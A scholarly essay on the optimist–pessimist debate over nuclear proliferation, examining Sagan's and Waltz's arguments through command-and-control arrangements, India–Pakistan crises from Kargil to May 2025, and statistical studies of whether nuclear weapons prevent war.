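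Sagan's second reason is secrecy. Israel, South Africa and, until 1998, India and Pakistan developed their weapons covertly. In such programmes, few people know enough to question safety practices, and there is no public debate to challenge the interests of the scientists and officers in charge. Covert programmes also cannot run full-scale tests, which makes safety devices harder to develop. South African engineers concluded that their first device could not meet the safety and security standards they were drawing up. This supports Sagan's point about untested designs, but it also shows that a secret programme can find its own mistakes.

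Sagan also pointed to short warning times. When the threat came from bombers, the superpowers had many hours to check whether an alarm was real. That fell to about thirty minutes when intercontinental missiles arrived in the 1960s, and to less than ten when missile submarines began patrolling off their coasts in the 1970s. By then they had decades of experience. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have very little time from the start, which makes their forces "tightly coupled" in Perrow's terms, and their warning systems may also be worse.

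The fourth danger is predelegation. Optimists expected new nuclear rulers to avoid it for fear of coups and disobedience. Saddam Hussein had good reason to share that fear, but during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 he gave senior commanders in his Special Security Organization advance authority over 25 missiles with biological warheads and 50 chemical warheads. They were to fire at Israel if they believed that Israel or the US-led coalition had attacked Baghdad with nuclear weapons. They might conclude this from what they saw or from losing all contact with the capital. Saddam had described a similar order to visiting American senators in April 1990.

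Conventional bombing can also cut communications, and it can look like a nuclear attack. On 28 January 1991, American aircraft hit a large ammunition bunker near Basra. The explosion was so big that the Soviet Union and Israel, which saw it in satellite data, asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon. After another explosion, someone announced over an open radio channel that "the blokes have just nuked Kuwait." Iraqi officers watching either explosion could have mistaken it for a nuclear attack.

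No Iraqi commander fired, so the orders did not cause the disaster that Sagan feared. Saddam also entrusted them to an organization that protected him, which was more cautious than giving them to the regular army. The case is still good evidence that a dictator who distrusts his officers may delegate to them when he fears decapitation. It is weaker evidence about nuclear weapons, because a ruler with only a few might guard them more closely.

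Sagan's last reason is domestic unrest. Waltz had asked whom the rivals in a civil war would aim nuclear weapons at, but unrest could cause an accident even if nobody meant to use the weapons. Factions might fight over a base where warheads are stored, or unpaid staff might sabotage equipment. In 1992 a programmer at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania reported a virus in its safety computers. Investigators concluded that he had planted it himself to earn a bonus. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across China. He knew the risks, but he thought the weapons programme needed a visible success to protect it from radicals.

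These dangers come from poverty, secrecy, geography and politics, not from having a small arsenal. A state with few weapons might therefore avoid several of the dangers by keeping its weapons unassembled. Sagan accepted this, writing that the safety problems would stay largely dormant until new nuclear states deployed assembled weapons, and that the good record so far was probably temporary.

### Simple forces in storage

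In his 1997 article "Less Is More", Jordan Seng argued that minor nuclear states have advantages in command and control. Knopf cites him for the point, which Waltz had also made, that small forces are easy to move and hide. A state that trusts its hiding places has less need to keep weapons on alert or give officers advance authority to use them, so concealment can ease both halves of the dilemma.

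David Karl's *Lessons for Proliferation Scholarship in South Asia* (2001) says that both camps accept that any arsenal carries some risk of accidental war, but disagree about how large that risk is in a new one. Optimists expect poor states to build few weapons and leave them unready, which makes tight control easier. In their view, small rival forces also have little to spare for attacking each other's weapons, simple forces have fewer ways to go badly wrong, and a country without advanced warning systems will receive fewer false warnings. Sagan listed unreliable warning as a danger, but optimists think having no warning system is safer, provided the government does not plan to launch on warning.

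South Asia seemed to support this. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, but in January 2001 the US Defense Department thought India would still need between a few days and a week to assemble and deploy a few weapons. Pakistan probably stored its weapons as components too. Its military ruler, Pervez Musharraf, said there was no nuclear button as long as warheads and missiles were in different places. India's foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, said retaliation "does not have to be instantaneous; it has to be effective and assured." Karl concluded provisionally that the evidence supported the optimists far better than the pessimists.

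His account of India also contains the best evidence against that conclusion. When V. P. Singh became prime minister in late 1989, he was alarmed to learn that nuclear decisions were left to the prime minister and a scientific adviser. Nobody had settled who would make those decisions if an attack on Delhi killed the leadership. Officials then wrote detailed instructions for obtaining and using the weapons. They left these instructions with a military commander, who was to open them in a nuclear war. This was a form of predelegation, which India had needed even though its force was very small and kept in storage.

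Until 1995, India apparently kept all its unassembled warhead components at one research centre in Trombay, where a single successful attack could have disarmed the country. Two decades after its first nuclear test, India made sensible reforms, moving components to at least one other site and requiring at least three agencies to cooperate in assembling warheads and entering the launch codes.

### Feaver's objections and Knopf's trade-off

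Feaver thought that a small arsenal could increase the pressure to loosen control. He used "time-urgency" for how strongly a state believes its weapons must be ready for rapid use. This pressure is greatest for a state with few weapons, little territory and a nuclear-armed enemy, because one attack might destroy everything. Such a state has the most reason to disperse its weapons and delegate authority, although its small size should make central control easy. Seng's argument answers this concern only if hiding the weapons works and the state trusts that it will.

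Feaver also objected to the secrecy that helps to hide small arsenals. Karl quotes his warning that leaders of an opaque programme "may have grave misconceptions about what their arsenals can and cannot do". Pessimists cited reports of confusion and haste when Israel decided to arm its nuclear weapons during the 1973 war. Soldiers who have never handled a warhead may have to assemble, move and perhaps fire one during a crisis. Karl himself reported that Indian military units had not rehearsed the nuclear operations they might have to carry out, because civilians excluded them from planning. This exclusion prevented unauthorized use in peacetime but left the units inexperienced for an emergency.

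Feaver (1997), in *Neooptimists and the enduring problem of nuclear proliferation*, listed rival predictions of the two camps and hoped research would settle which was right. In 2002 Knopf answered that research could not, because the dispute was about a rare event that had not yet happened. He proposed treating the dispute as a trade-off in which nuclear weapons make some wars less likely but also create a risk of nuclear use, so that the question becomes how much of that risk is worth accepting.

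In its simplest form, the weapons are worth having only if

fall in chance of conventional war × harm of conventional war > added chance of nuclear war × harm of nuclear war.

If a nuclear war would be 100 times as harmful as a conventional one, cutting the chance of conventional war by 50 percentage points would justify adding at most half a percentage point to the chance of nuclear war.

Knopf also wanted governments to consider the harm nuclear weapons can do to the economy, the environment, health and domestic politics, and to look for other ways to achieve peace. South Africa fought several regional conflicts during its nuclear programme and has been at peace with its neighbours since giving up the bomb. Relations between Argentina and Brazil also improved after they gave up the option of building nuclear weapons. Knopf did not claim that disarmament caused either change, since both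 regions were changing in other ways. He accepted that a state facing a dire enough threat might still want nuclear weapons.

### What storage gains and loses

Sagan advised the superpowers to store weapon components apart, as some of the newest nuclear states did, which put him surprisingly close to Seng and Karl. He even worried that American help with safety might persuade new nuclear states that they could safely run large forces on high alert. The two sides largely agreed about which kind of force is safest, but disagreed about whether frightened governments and ambitious armed forces would keep their forces that way.

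A hypothetical example shows why small arsenals might not be easier to control. One state keeps the nuclear cores of its ten warheads in one store and the other parts in a second, and needs three days to assemble them. Another state has ten complete weapons on ten hidden trucks, whose crews can fire without a code. An attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each store or truck.

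The chance that at least one truck survives is about 65 per cent. The stored force is far weaker, because losing either store makes all ten warheads useless. Both survive with probability

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,

or 1 per cent. That is roughly the break-even point from the earlier example, where retaliation costs the attacker 100 times what he could gain. Spreading the cores over five sites and the other parts over five more would help. The chance that at least one site of each kind survives is (1 − 0.9^5)², or about 17 per cent, although someone would still have to bring the surviving parts together after the attack.

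The stored force is much safer from its owner's mistakes. Suppose each truck crew has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing without a valid order during a crisis. With ten crews, the chance that at least one fires is about 1 per cent in each crisis and about 18 per cent over twenty crises. The crews' mistakes may not be independent, since a false report that the capital has been destroyed could reach all of them at once. A force stored in pieces has almost no such risk, and a false alarm would probably be cleared up long before anyone could act on it.

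In a crisis, the government with the stored force has to decide whether to assemble it. If it does, an enemy who notices can expect the chance of retaliation to rise from 1 to 65 per cent within three days, so an enemy considering an attack has reason to launch it at once. If the government waits to avoid alarming the enemy, its weapons stay exposed, and an attack that kills the leaders may leave nobody to order their assembly. The government with the trucks can wait and negotiate, but must trust ten crews for as long as the crisis lasts. Storage is therefore the better choice only for a state that does not expect a surprise attack.

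### Who holds the weapons

In 2022 Arceneaux and Feaver surveyed eight nuclear forces other than those of the two superpowers for Narang and Sagan's book. They classed states as delegative if they give commanders the ability to fire in peacetime, conditional if they do so early in a crisis, and assertive if they wait until late in one. Much of the evidence is uncertain, especially for France, Israel and North Korea.

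| State | When commanders can fire | What holds them back before then |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | In peacetime | Professional discipline; no coded locks |
| France (Cold War) | Apparently in peacetime | A presidential code that crews could probably do without |
| Pakistan | Early in a crisis | Separated parts and simple code locks |
| North Korea | Probably early in a crisis | Party control of the warheads; no known locks |
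| India | Late in a crisis | Codes, and traditionally separate storage |
| China | Late in a crisis | Separate storage under political supervision |
| Israel | Apparently late in a crisis | Civilian control and probably some separate storage |
| South Africa (1980s) | Late in a crisis | Bombs in two halves in separate vaults |

South Africa comes closest to the force that optimists imagined. It had six bombs, and reaching them required parallel orders through the defence and energy ministries. But it faced no major external threat while it had them. Britain has the loosest control in the table, although it is rich, stable and experienced. Each new prime minister writes a letter telling submarine commanders what to do if they lose contact with the government, and the crews are physically able to launch at any time. Arceneaux and Feaver attribute this loose control mainly to the armed forces'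 long influence over nuclear decisions, and perhaps to bureaucratic habit.

All eight arsenals are or were small by superpower standards, so size alone cannot explain such different arrangements. Severe conventional threats explain them better than nuclear threats do. China and India have faced nuclear-armed rivals and kept tight control, while France during the Cold War, Pakistan and North Korea all faced a severe conventional threat, and none of them kept the weapons under central control until late in a crisis. This is a problem for Waltz, who thought that small nuclear forces would be most credible when a state might lose everything in a conventional war, because those states have the strongest reason to hand weapons to their soldiers early.

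Pakistan's prime minister officially chairs the National Command Authority, which oversees the weapons, but in practice the military-led Strategic Plans Division controls them. In peacetime Pakistan stores the cores apart from the detonators. As a crisis grows, it would probably assemble the weapons and authorize field commanders to use them, in order to deter India's stronger conventional forces. Technical teams on the bases can probably bypass the code locks. Pakistan gets much of the safety of storage in peacetime, but it has to assemble the weapons and delegate their use when fear and confusion are greatest. Arceneaux and Feaver warn that India might misread these preparations as an attack, and that officers might be getting ready to fire while politicians try to calm the crisis. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) also treats early delegation as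 a danger to stability.

India's prime minister has strict control over nuclear use, and a separate chain of command keeps nuclear operations apart from conventional ones. Until at least the mid-2000s, one civilian agency held the nuclear cores and another held the rest of each warhead. India has since deployed more missiles in sealed canisters with the warheads already attached, so it now relies more on codes and less on physical separation. Missile submarines also have to carry their warheads with them, because a crew on patrol cannot collect them from land. Pessimists had expected security pressures to push new nuclear states towards assembled weapons, and this seems to be happening in India, though much more slowly than they predicted.

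Arceneaux and Feaver suggested that both optimists and pessimists had reason to be modest. Contrary to what optimists expected, several of the eight states had loosened control in peacetime or planned to do so early in a crisis. But none had used a nuclear weapon by accident or without authority, and no crisis between them had become nuclear.

North Korea is the hardest case for the optimists. A 2013 law allowed nuclear use only on the supreme commander's final order, and a committee of the ruling party kept the warheads in peacetime. But in 2016 state media said the weapons must be ready to fire at any moment. A new law in September 2022 kept command in Kim Jong Un's hands but required an automatic and immediate nuclear strike, following a plan made in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system.

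The rule is meant to deter a strike on Kim. It resembles Saddam's orders of 1990 but is broader, because the attack on the command system does not have to be nuclear. A conventional strike that cut communications could trigger it, as could a breakdown that officers mistook for an attack. The law does not specify who would launch the weapons. If the party committee still holds all the warheads when Kim is killed, there may be nobody able to carry out the plan, so the threat is real only if some officers already have weapons they can fire without him.

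## India and Pakistan as the test case, 1998 to 2026

India and Pakistan have fought each other several times since both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, whereas no war has tested North Korea's launch rules. In those 1998 tests, India set off five devices and Pakistan then claimed six, five to match India's and one to answer India's 1974 test. Waltz and Sagan argued about the two countries in the 2002 edition of their book, and scholars have used the region to test their theories since.

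### Hostile neighbours with small arsenals

*The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* (Sagan, 2001) contrasts India and Pakistan with the superpowers, which were on opposite sides of the globe and claimed none of each other's land. India and Pakistan share a border, dispute Kashmir and had fought four wars by 2001. Their arsenals were small, and their capitals were close to the border. Civilians controlled India's weapons, but the army controlled Pakistan's even under civilian governments. Benazir Bhutto, prime minister during a 1990 crisis over Kashmir, said the army did not consult her before ordering the assembly of Pakistan's first nuclear weapon.

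These conditions favour Sagan, just as the wealth and discipline of the American forces favoured his opponents. Karl remarks that South Asia would seem a very unlikely place for nuclear weapons to spread peacefully. If deterrence works there, that is better evidence for Waltz than its success between calmer neighbours would be. Karl also calls the region a Rorschach test, because each camp can find plenty of facts there to support its view.

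The contrast between a cautious India under civilians and a reckless Pakistan under soldiers is too simple. In the winter of 1986–87 the Indian army held an exercise called Brasstacks near the border with about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks, and Pakistan moved its own forces in response. Sagan argues that the Indian army chief, General Sundarji, wanted to provoke Pakistan so that he would have an excuse to destroy its nuclear programme, although most historians had treated the crisis as a misunderstanding. Another Indian general wrote in his memoirs that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi knew nothing of the plan. Gandhi then considered an attack, until an adviser persuaded him that there was too much to lose. Sagan's account of Sundarji's motives rests on the word of two fellow officers, but if it is right, a general nearly started a preventive war in a democracy with unusually strict civilian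 control.

### How a nuclear shield could encourage small wars

A simple inequality shows how safety from all-out nuclear war can encourage smaller wars, as the stability–instability paradox holds. Suppose that a limited attack would bring a net gain g if it stayed limited, and that it has a chance p of growing into a nuclear war that would cost L. The attack is worthwhile only if

g > p × L.

If L is 1,000 times g, the attacker can accept a p of up to 0.1 per cent. The more confident he is that neither government would start a nuclear war, the lower he will estimate p to be, and the more attractive a small attack becomes.

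The shield works only if the victim also holds back, and Karl treats this restraint as the other half of the paradox. After the 1998 tests, a senior Indian intelligence official complained that nuclear weapons had forced India to "raise the threshold of tolerance" for attacks in Kashmir. But the attacker must think escalation unlikely, while the victim must think it likely enough to make hitting back unwise. If the victim comes to share the attacker's low estimate, it can answer one limited attack with another. India has moved towards this view since 1999.

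According to Karl, some analysts believe that Pakistan's nuclear programme emboldened it to support rebels in Indian Punjab in the 1980s and in Kashmir in the 1990s. The timing fits, but Pakistan had also gone to war over Kashmir in 1965, before it had nuclear weapons. The bomb may therefore have made an old policy safer for Pakistan without being the reason for it.

### Kargil, 1999

In May 1999 India discovered that Pakistani troops and irregular fighters had occupied mountain posts near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. For almost two months Indian soldiers attacked the posts and Indian jets bombed them, but India kept its forces on its own side of the line. It also prepared for attacks into Pakistan. Prime Minister Vajpayee told Washington that he might have to order them, and American satellite images showed India readying tanks and heavy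 artillery in Rajasthan, well to the south.

The fighting ended in July, when Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif flew to Washington and promised to withdraw. President Clinton gave him political cover by promising to take a personal interest in Kashmir. Sagan puts the combined death toll at over 1,000 soldiers, which affects how datasets classify the conflict. Karl gives 474 Indian dead and no firm figure for Pakistan, which denied that its forces had taken part. Sharif's decision to withdraw contributed to the coup that overthrew him in October.

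Both countries also prepared nuclear forces to some extent. Pakistan's foreign secretary warned that his country would use "any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory. According to Karl, Pakistan deployed missiles and India raised the readiness of its arsenal, though it is uncertain whether either side assembled any warheads. He found no evidence that either was preparing to strike first, and the two militaries spoke by telephone to make sure neither side would use nuclear weapons.

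Waltz had written in 1981 that deterrence would not cover shadowy and disputed claims, and Kashmir is the obvious example. In the 2002 edition of the book, he said Kargil had again shown that deterrence does not firmly protect disputed land but does limit the violence. The best evidence that it limits violence is India's refusal to cross the Line of Control, even though this meant attacking uphill. But India had another reason to stay on its own side, because doing so made Pakistan look like the aggressor and helped win American support.

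Sagan argues that the Pakistani army planned a clever surprise and gave little thought to how India or the rest of the world would respond. Its leaders apparently believed that the nuclear balance let them attack in Kashmir with impunity. General Pervez Musharraf, the army chief, had said publicly a few weeks earlier that nuclear weapons made conventional war less likely but low-level conflict more likely. At the height of the fighting, army leaders insisted there was "no chance" of a full-scale war, while Sharif said he was trying to avoid a nuclear one. The army also failed to keep its role secret. Some soldiers carried their military identity cards into battle, and India intercepted a telephone call in which Musharraf discussed the operation.

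Waltz can therefore explain well why Kargil stayed small, and Sagan why it began. Waltz had expected any ruler who could lose a city to be careful, but Pakistan's generals started the fight within a year of their first nuclear test. Sagan also worried about the lessons each side drew. Musharraf's government maintained that Sharif had lost his nerve, and India believed that its threats had forced Pakistan out. Each could conclude that standing firm would make the other back down next time.

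### The standoff of 2001–02

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament and killed nine people. India blamed militant groups based in Pakistan and moved hundreds of thousands of troops to the border, where Pakistan's army faced them for ten months. The danger of war was greatest after militants killed more than 30 people, many of them soldiers' wives and children, at an Indian army camp in Kashmir in May 2002. In June Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, obtained a promise from President Musharraf to stop militants crossing into Indian Kashmir, and India began to withdraw in October. The armies never fought a battle, but hundreds of Indian soldiers died in accidents, many of them while handling mines.

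The 2001–2002 standoff is probably Waltz's strongest case in South Asia. India had the larger army, had deployed it, and had suffered two serious provocations, but still did not attack. Sagan's supporters can answer that India took weeks to mobilize, which gave Washington time to intervene, and that Armitage gave Indian leaders a way to stand down without appearing weak.

The Indian army concluded that it had been too slow. It developed a doctrine called Cold Start, which South Asian Voices (2025) describes as a plan to seize territory quickly and trade it for concessions. Pakistan developed short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invading army. In a later essay, Karl acknowledged that such weapons make unauthorized and inadvertent escalation a bigger problem, but still thought deterrence in the region was less precarious than many observers feared. In Perrow's terms, both armies responded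 to the crisis by tightening the coupling, so diplomats, who had months to resolve that crisis, might have only days to resolve the next one.

### The air strikes of 2019

India did not retaliate militarily after gunmen killed more than 160 people in Mumbai in 2008. Its restraint then weakened step by step. In 2016, after militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri, Indian troops raided across the Line of Control. In February 2019 a bombing at Pulwama killed 40 Indian paramilitaries, and Indian aircraft attacked a site near Balakot, in Pakistan proper. Narang and Sagan note that no nuclear state had previously used air power against the undisputed territory of another.

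Pakistan launched its own air raid the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. It released him two days later, and the crisis subsided. The air strikes seem to have killed few people, if any, although India claimed to have killed many militants. During the air battle, Indian air defences also shot down an Indian helicopter, killing six airmen and a civilian. The head of India's air force later called this a big mistake.

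On Waltz's reading, both governments showed that they could hit back while avoiding heavy casualties, and Pakistan returned the captured pilot because it wanted to end the crisis. Narang and Sagan attribute the outcome largely to luck. If the pilot had died in the crash, Pakistan might not have been able to calm India by returning him, and the bombs that fell in empty fields could easily have hit a barracks. The helicopter is a clear example of what Sagan feared, since a trained Indian crew under pressure destroyed one of India's own aircraft by mistake. Pakistan had nothing to retaliate for because the helicopter was Indian.

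### A missile launched by mistake, March 2022

In 2001 Sagan had warned of accidents, and he already had examples. In January that year India's defence secretary visited a factory that made Milan anti-tank missiles. The manager accidentally touched the start button of a live missile, which flew through the body of the programme's quality control officer and killed him. Just before Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998, intelligence officers told Sharif that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to attack the test site. Pakistan armed strike aircraft and deployed missiles aimed at India. A stray fighter, or an Israeli cargo plane carrying the Israeli prime minister's armoured cars, may have prompted the warning, or the officers may have invented the threat to make Sharif go ahead with the tests.

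Sagan also doubted that either country would learn from such incidents, because neither had an independent body to supervise its nuclear weapons. The director of India's main weapons laboratory appointed the safety board that was supposed to monitor the laboratory. Neither country had a programme like the American one, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons and removes between 2.5 and 5 per cent of them each year.

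On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew 124 kilometres into the country, according to The National Interest's *How India's Misguided Missile Could Have Sparked a Nuclear War*, and crashed near the city of Mian Channu. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement* calls this the first time a cruise missile from one nuclear-armed state had landed in another. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance.

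That explanation is incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* reports that someone had apparently loaded target coordinates into the missile. According to Indian defence sources, someone would also have had to bypass the safety locks and enter launch codes to launch it. The missile apparently had no self-destruct mechanism, so nobody could stop it after launch. Scientific American's *India's Inadvertent Missile Launch Underscores the Risk of Accidental Nuclear Warfare* takes Perrow's view of the event and places it in a long history of military accidents in India.

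India's response also resembles what Sagan described in American organizations. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* recounts that the air force dismissed three officers. Pakistan complained that India was blaming individual error to cover up systemic faults, and demanded a joint investigation, which India did not accept. The officers may well have been at fault, but dismissing them does not explain how the launch got past several safeguards.

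The accident did not escalate, partly because the missile was unarmed and killed nobody. Kimball, in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, adds that it did not hit a military target and that Pakistan did not fire back. It was also a single missile in a quiet month, which is an unlikely way for a real attack to begin. Waltz could fairly argue that Pakistan was able to wait, as the United States had during the false alarm over Tampa, because one missile could not disarm it.

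India's accidental missile launch in 2022 fell outside a crisis, which was lucky but not remarkably so. The four crises of 1999, 2001–02, 2019 and 2025 lasted about 420 days in total, or roughly 4 per cent of the time since the 1998 tests, so an accident on a random day would have about one chance in 25 of falling within a crisis. The true chance is probably higher, because crews load, move and prepare far more missiles in a crisis than in peacetime. During the 2025 crisis, India fired BrahMos missiles into Pakistan on purpose, and Pakistan could not then have told an accidental launch from another attack.

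### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of sponsoring the attack and suspended their Indus water-sharing treaty. Pakistan denied involvement, suggested that India had staged the attack, and said it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

India struck nine sites shortly after midnight on 7 May. It said all were terrorist camps, and it deliberately avoided military targets. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, says two were in the heart of Pakistani Punjab, where India had not attacked since the 1971 war. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. It claimed six, and Clary finds evidence for up to four. He thinks the fighting could have ended there, with each side able to claim success, but Pakistan's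 leaders apparently decided they had not done enough to restore deterrence.

Over the next two nights the countries attacked each other with drones and disagreed about who was escalating. India said Pakistan had sent drones and missiles against fifteen places on the night of 7 May, and India attacked Pakistani air defences in reply. Pakistan publicly denied the attack, so its people saw India's reply as fresh aggression. Even Pakistanis who knew about the attack may have thought strikes on Karachi and Lahore, the country's largest cities, were disproportionate.

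In the early hours of 10 May India attacked at least eleven military sites, including the Nur Khan air base beside Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters. The base is just over a mile from the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear planners, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. In the same report, Pakistan's foreign minister said the strike had left his country no option but to retaliate. Pakistan fired ballistic missiles and drones at Indian bases, with little visible effect. That morning Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the nuclear weapons. The defence minister denied it a few hours later.

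American diplomacy helped to end the fighting that afternoon. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance had called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after receiving alarming intelligence, he telephoned Prime Minister Modi to warn of dramatic escalation. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) reconstructs the last hours before the ceasefire. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief at about 8 a.m. and to its foreign minister soon afterwards, and in one of those calls he secured Pakistan's agreement to seek a ceasefire. Pakistan's director of military operations then called his Indian counterpart on their hotline, but the Indian general was reportedly in a meeting and did not pick up. They spoke four hours later and agreed on a ceasefire in another call that afternoon.

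Clary estimates that fewer than 200 people died, more than 50 of them in shelling near the Line of Control. He also found less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises. But the weapons and targets went well beyond those of 2019. India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, Pakistan used conventionally armed ballistic missiles against India for the first time, and both sent attack drones.

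A follower of Waltz would point out that neither army tried to seize territory and no crewed aircraft crossed the border. Both governments chose their targets with some care and stopped after four days. In 2001 Sagan had warned that Indian plans to bomb Pakistani air bases could create "use it or lose it" pressure on Pakistan's nuclear forces. India has now carried out such an attack, and Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons. One of the bases was Sargodha, where, according to Sagan, road builders had revealed the site of hidden missiles by building unusually wide turns. But the strikes on the bases lasted only one night, and Clary cautions that Pakistan may have found the attack on Nur Khan more threatening than India intended.

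Sagan had also feared that Indian missile defences would revive thoughts of preventive war, since Pakistan had relatively few warheads and missiles. Clary thinks many, and perhaps all, of the ballistic missiles Pakistan fired on 10 May missed or were intercepted. The performance of India's defences against a few conventional missiles is a poor guide to how they would perform against a nuclear attack, but Indian officers might now be overconfident and readier to press hard in the next crisis, as Powell's model predicts.

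McClafferty's 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials suggest that such confidence is common on both sides. India thinks it proved that it can punish Pakistan below the nuclear threshold, which Modi has described as the new normal. Pakistan thinks it proved the opposite, because it hit back and India stopped. McClafferty sees the crisis as an intense case of the stability–instability paradox, in which both sides took greater conventional risks because they thought they could control escalation. Many Pakistani experts reject the label, arguing that Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons early so that India has no room for a limited war.

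Neither country seems to have become much more cautious since. Bhatnagar (2026), in *One year after their brief war, how close are India and Pakistan to another conflict*, found that trust was still low and the rhetoric had hardened. Global Southasia's *Southasia remains the world's likeliest nuclear flashpoint* (October 2026) described operational overconfidence as rising across the region. Pakistan has also given its army more formal power over the weapons. *Pakistan Nuclear Risks* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that a 2025 constitutional amendment centralized nuclear authority in one officer, the Chief of Defence Forces.

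### Evidence that could separate the two readings

The lack of nuclear use is only weak evidence for Waltz. Suppose his theory implies a 0.1 per cent chance of nuclear war in each crisis, and Sagan's implies 5 per cent. The chance of getting through four crises without nuclear war is then 99.6 per cent on Waltz's view and 81 per cent on Sagan's. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now give Waltz about a 55 per cent chance. It would take 46 safe crises in a row to make the odds ten to one in his favour, whereas a single nuclear war would be strong evidence for Sagan.

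The trend is also ambiguous. Waltz expected states to learn caution as they lived with nuclear weapons, but India struck progressively deeper into Pakistan in 2016, 2019 and 2025, though fewer people died in 2025 than at Kargil. The two governments may be getting better at controlling violence, or they may be getting used to risks that will eventually lead to violence they cannot control.

American diplomacy helped end the crises of 1999, 2002 and 2025, so it is hard to know what India and Pakistan would have done alone. Outside powers also tried to stop the war of 1971, before either country had the bomb, and India still split Pakistan in two. This suggests that mediation alone is not enough to keep a war small. But the two countries then went 27 years without another war, and for most of that time neither had an openly declared nuclear arsenal. Nuclear weapons may therefore not fully explain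 why fighting has stayed limited since 1998 either.

Mediation and deterrence are also hard to separate because fear of nuclear war brings in mediators. Vance, for example, changed his mind within a day. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) finds some merit in Trump's claim that American efforts prevented a nuclear war, although India insists that its disputes with Pakistan need no outside mediator. Waltz could count such help as one way nuclear weapons keep wars short. Sagan noted in 2001 that it might also have the opposite effect, because a weaker state may start a crisis in the hope that others will rescue it. American mediation also depends on Washington paying attention and on both sides being willing to listen.

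The best evidence would come from records of what leaders feared and what their armed forces were doing at the time. Minutes showing that Vajpayee in 2002 or Modi in 2025 called off a planned attack for fear of Pakistani warheads would support Waltz, while records of a nuclear unit that misread an order or moved weapons without its government's knowledge would support Sagan. The evidence from Kargil comes closest. It supports Sagan on how Pakistan's army planned the operation but does not settle why India held back. For 2025, the most useful document may be the intelligence that alarmed Washington on 9 May. Clary suggests it may have concerned a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces, which Pakistan has sometimes used to get American attention. If Pakistan's leaders ordered such a change as a signal, they were manipulating risk much as Powell describes. If officers made it on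 their own because they mistook a conventional attack for the start of a disarming strike, the crisis came much closer to the failure Sagan predicts.

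## Statistical tests of whether nuclear weapons prevent war, 1982 to 2026

Four crises between one pair of countries are too few to show whether nuclear weapons prevent war, so political scientists have used larger samples. They compare cases with and without nuclear weapons across every pair of states or every international crisis.

### The assumption behind selective proliferation

A year after Waltz's essay, Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, formalized the case for some spread of nuclear weapons in a mathematical model. They assumed that a conflict between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state may become nuclear, but that one between two nuclear states is unlikely to, because each fears retaliation. In their model, as more states get the weapons, the chance that a conflict between two states becomes nuclear first rises,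 then falls, and reaches zero when every state has them.

Counting pairs shows where this result comes from. If k of n states have nuclear weapons, and any two states are equally likely to quarrel, the share of quarrels between an armed state and an unarmed one is

2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1)).

Among ten states, the share of pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons is 20 per cent when one state has them, 56 per cent when five do and zero when all ten do. In a region of only two rivals, the share drops from 100 per cent to zero when the second gets the bomb, which is the appeal of arming a state that has a nuclear enemy. But worldwide, nine of the United Nations' 193 members have nuclear weapons, so about 9 per cent of pairs are one-sided. That share would rise until about half of all countries had the bomb, and would not fall back to 9 per cent until 184 did.

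The conclusion that the world is safe once every state is armed also depends on assuming that conflicts between two nuclear states never become nuclear. If 2 per cent of one-sided conflicts become nuclear, and 0.5 per cent of conflicts between two nuclear states do, universal armament is slightly more dangerous than a monopoly. With one armed state out of ten, 20 per cent of conflicts are one-sided, so the risk per conflict is 0.4 per cent. With all ten armed, the risk is 0.5 per cent, even though fear of retaliation makes each conflict three-quarters less likely to become nuclear than a one-sided one.

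*Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* presents a model in which states that account for accidental escalation may need larger conventional forces for deterrence. Waltz, by contrast, had expected new nuclear states to spend less on conventional arms.

Bueno de Mesquita and Riker thought the historical evidence supported their assumption and concluded that proliferation might be less dangerous than nuclear asymmetry. The atomic bombing of Japan in 1945 fits their view, since Japan could not retaliate in kind. But World War II is the only war in which anyone has used nuclear weapons, so there is little historical evidence for estimating the risk from proliferation or from asymmetry.

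### What the regressions found

Asal and Beardsley (2007), in *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior*, used the International Crisis Behavior project's database of crises between states to test whether violence was less severe when more participants had nuclear weapons. They found that crises involving nuclear states were more likely to end without violence, and that the likelihood of war fell further with each additional nuclear participant. This held after they controlled for conventional strength.

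The article won a prize, and the jury said in a statement published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) that the findings supported Waltz's claim that a world with nuclear weapons could be safer. But Asal and Beardsley did not think their results showed that adding nuclear states to a crisis could prevent war. They also said the results could not be used to assess other risks of proliferation, which include most of what worries Sagan.

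*Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) examined all crises from 1945 to 2000. It found that opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to turn to violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Waltz's theory explains this restraint better than it explains why crises kept occurring.

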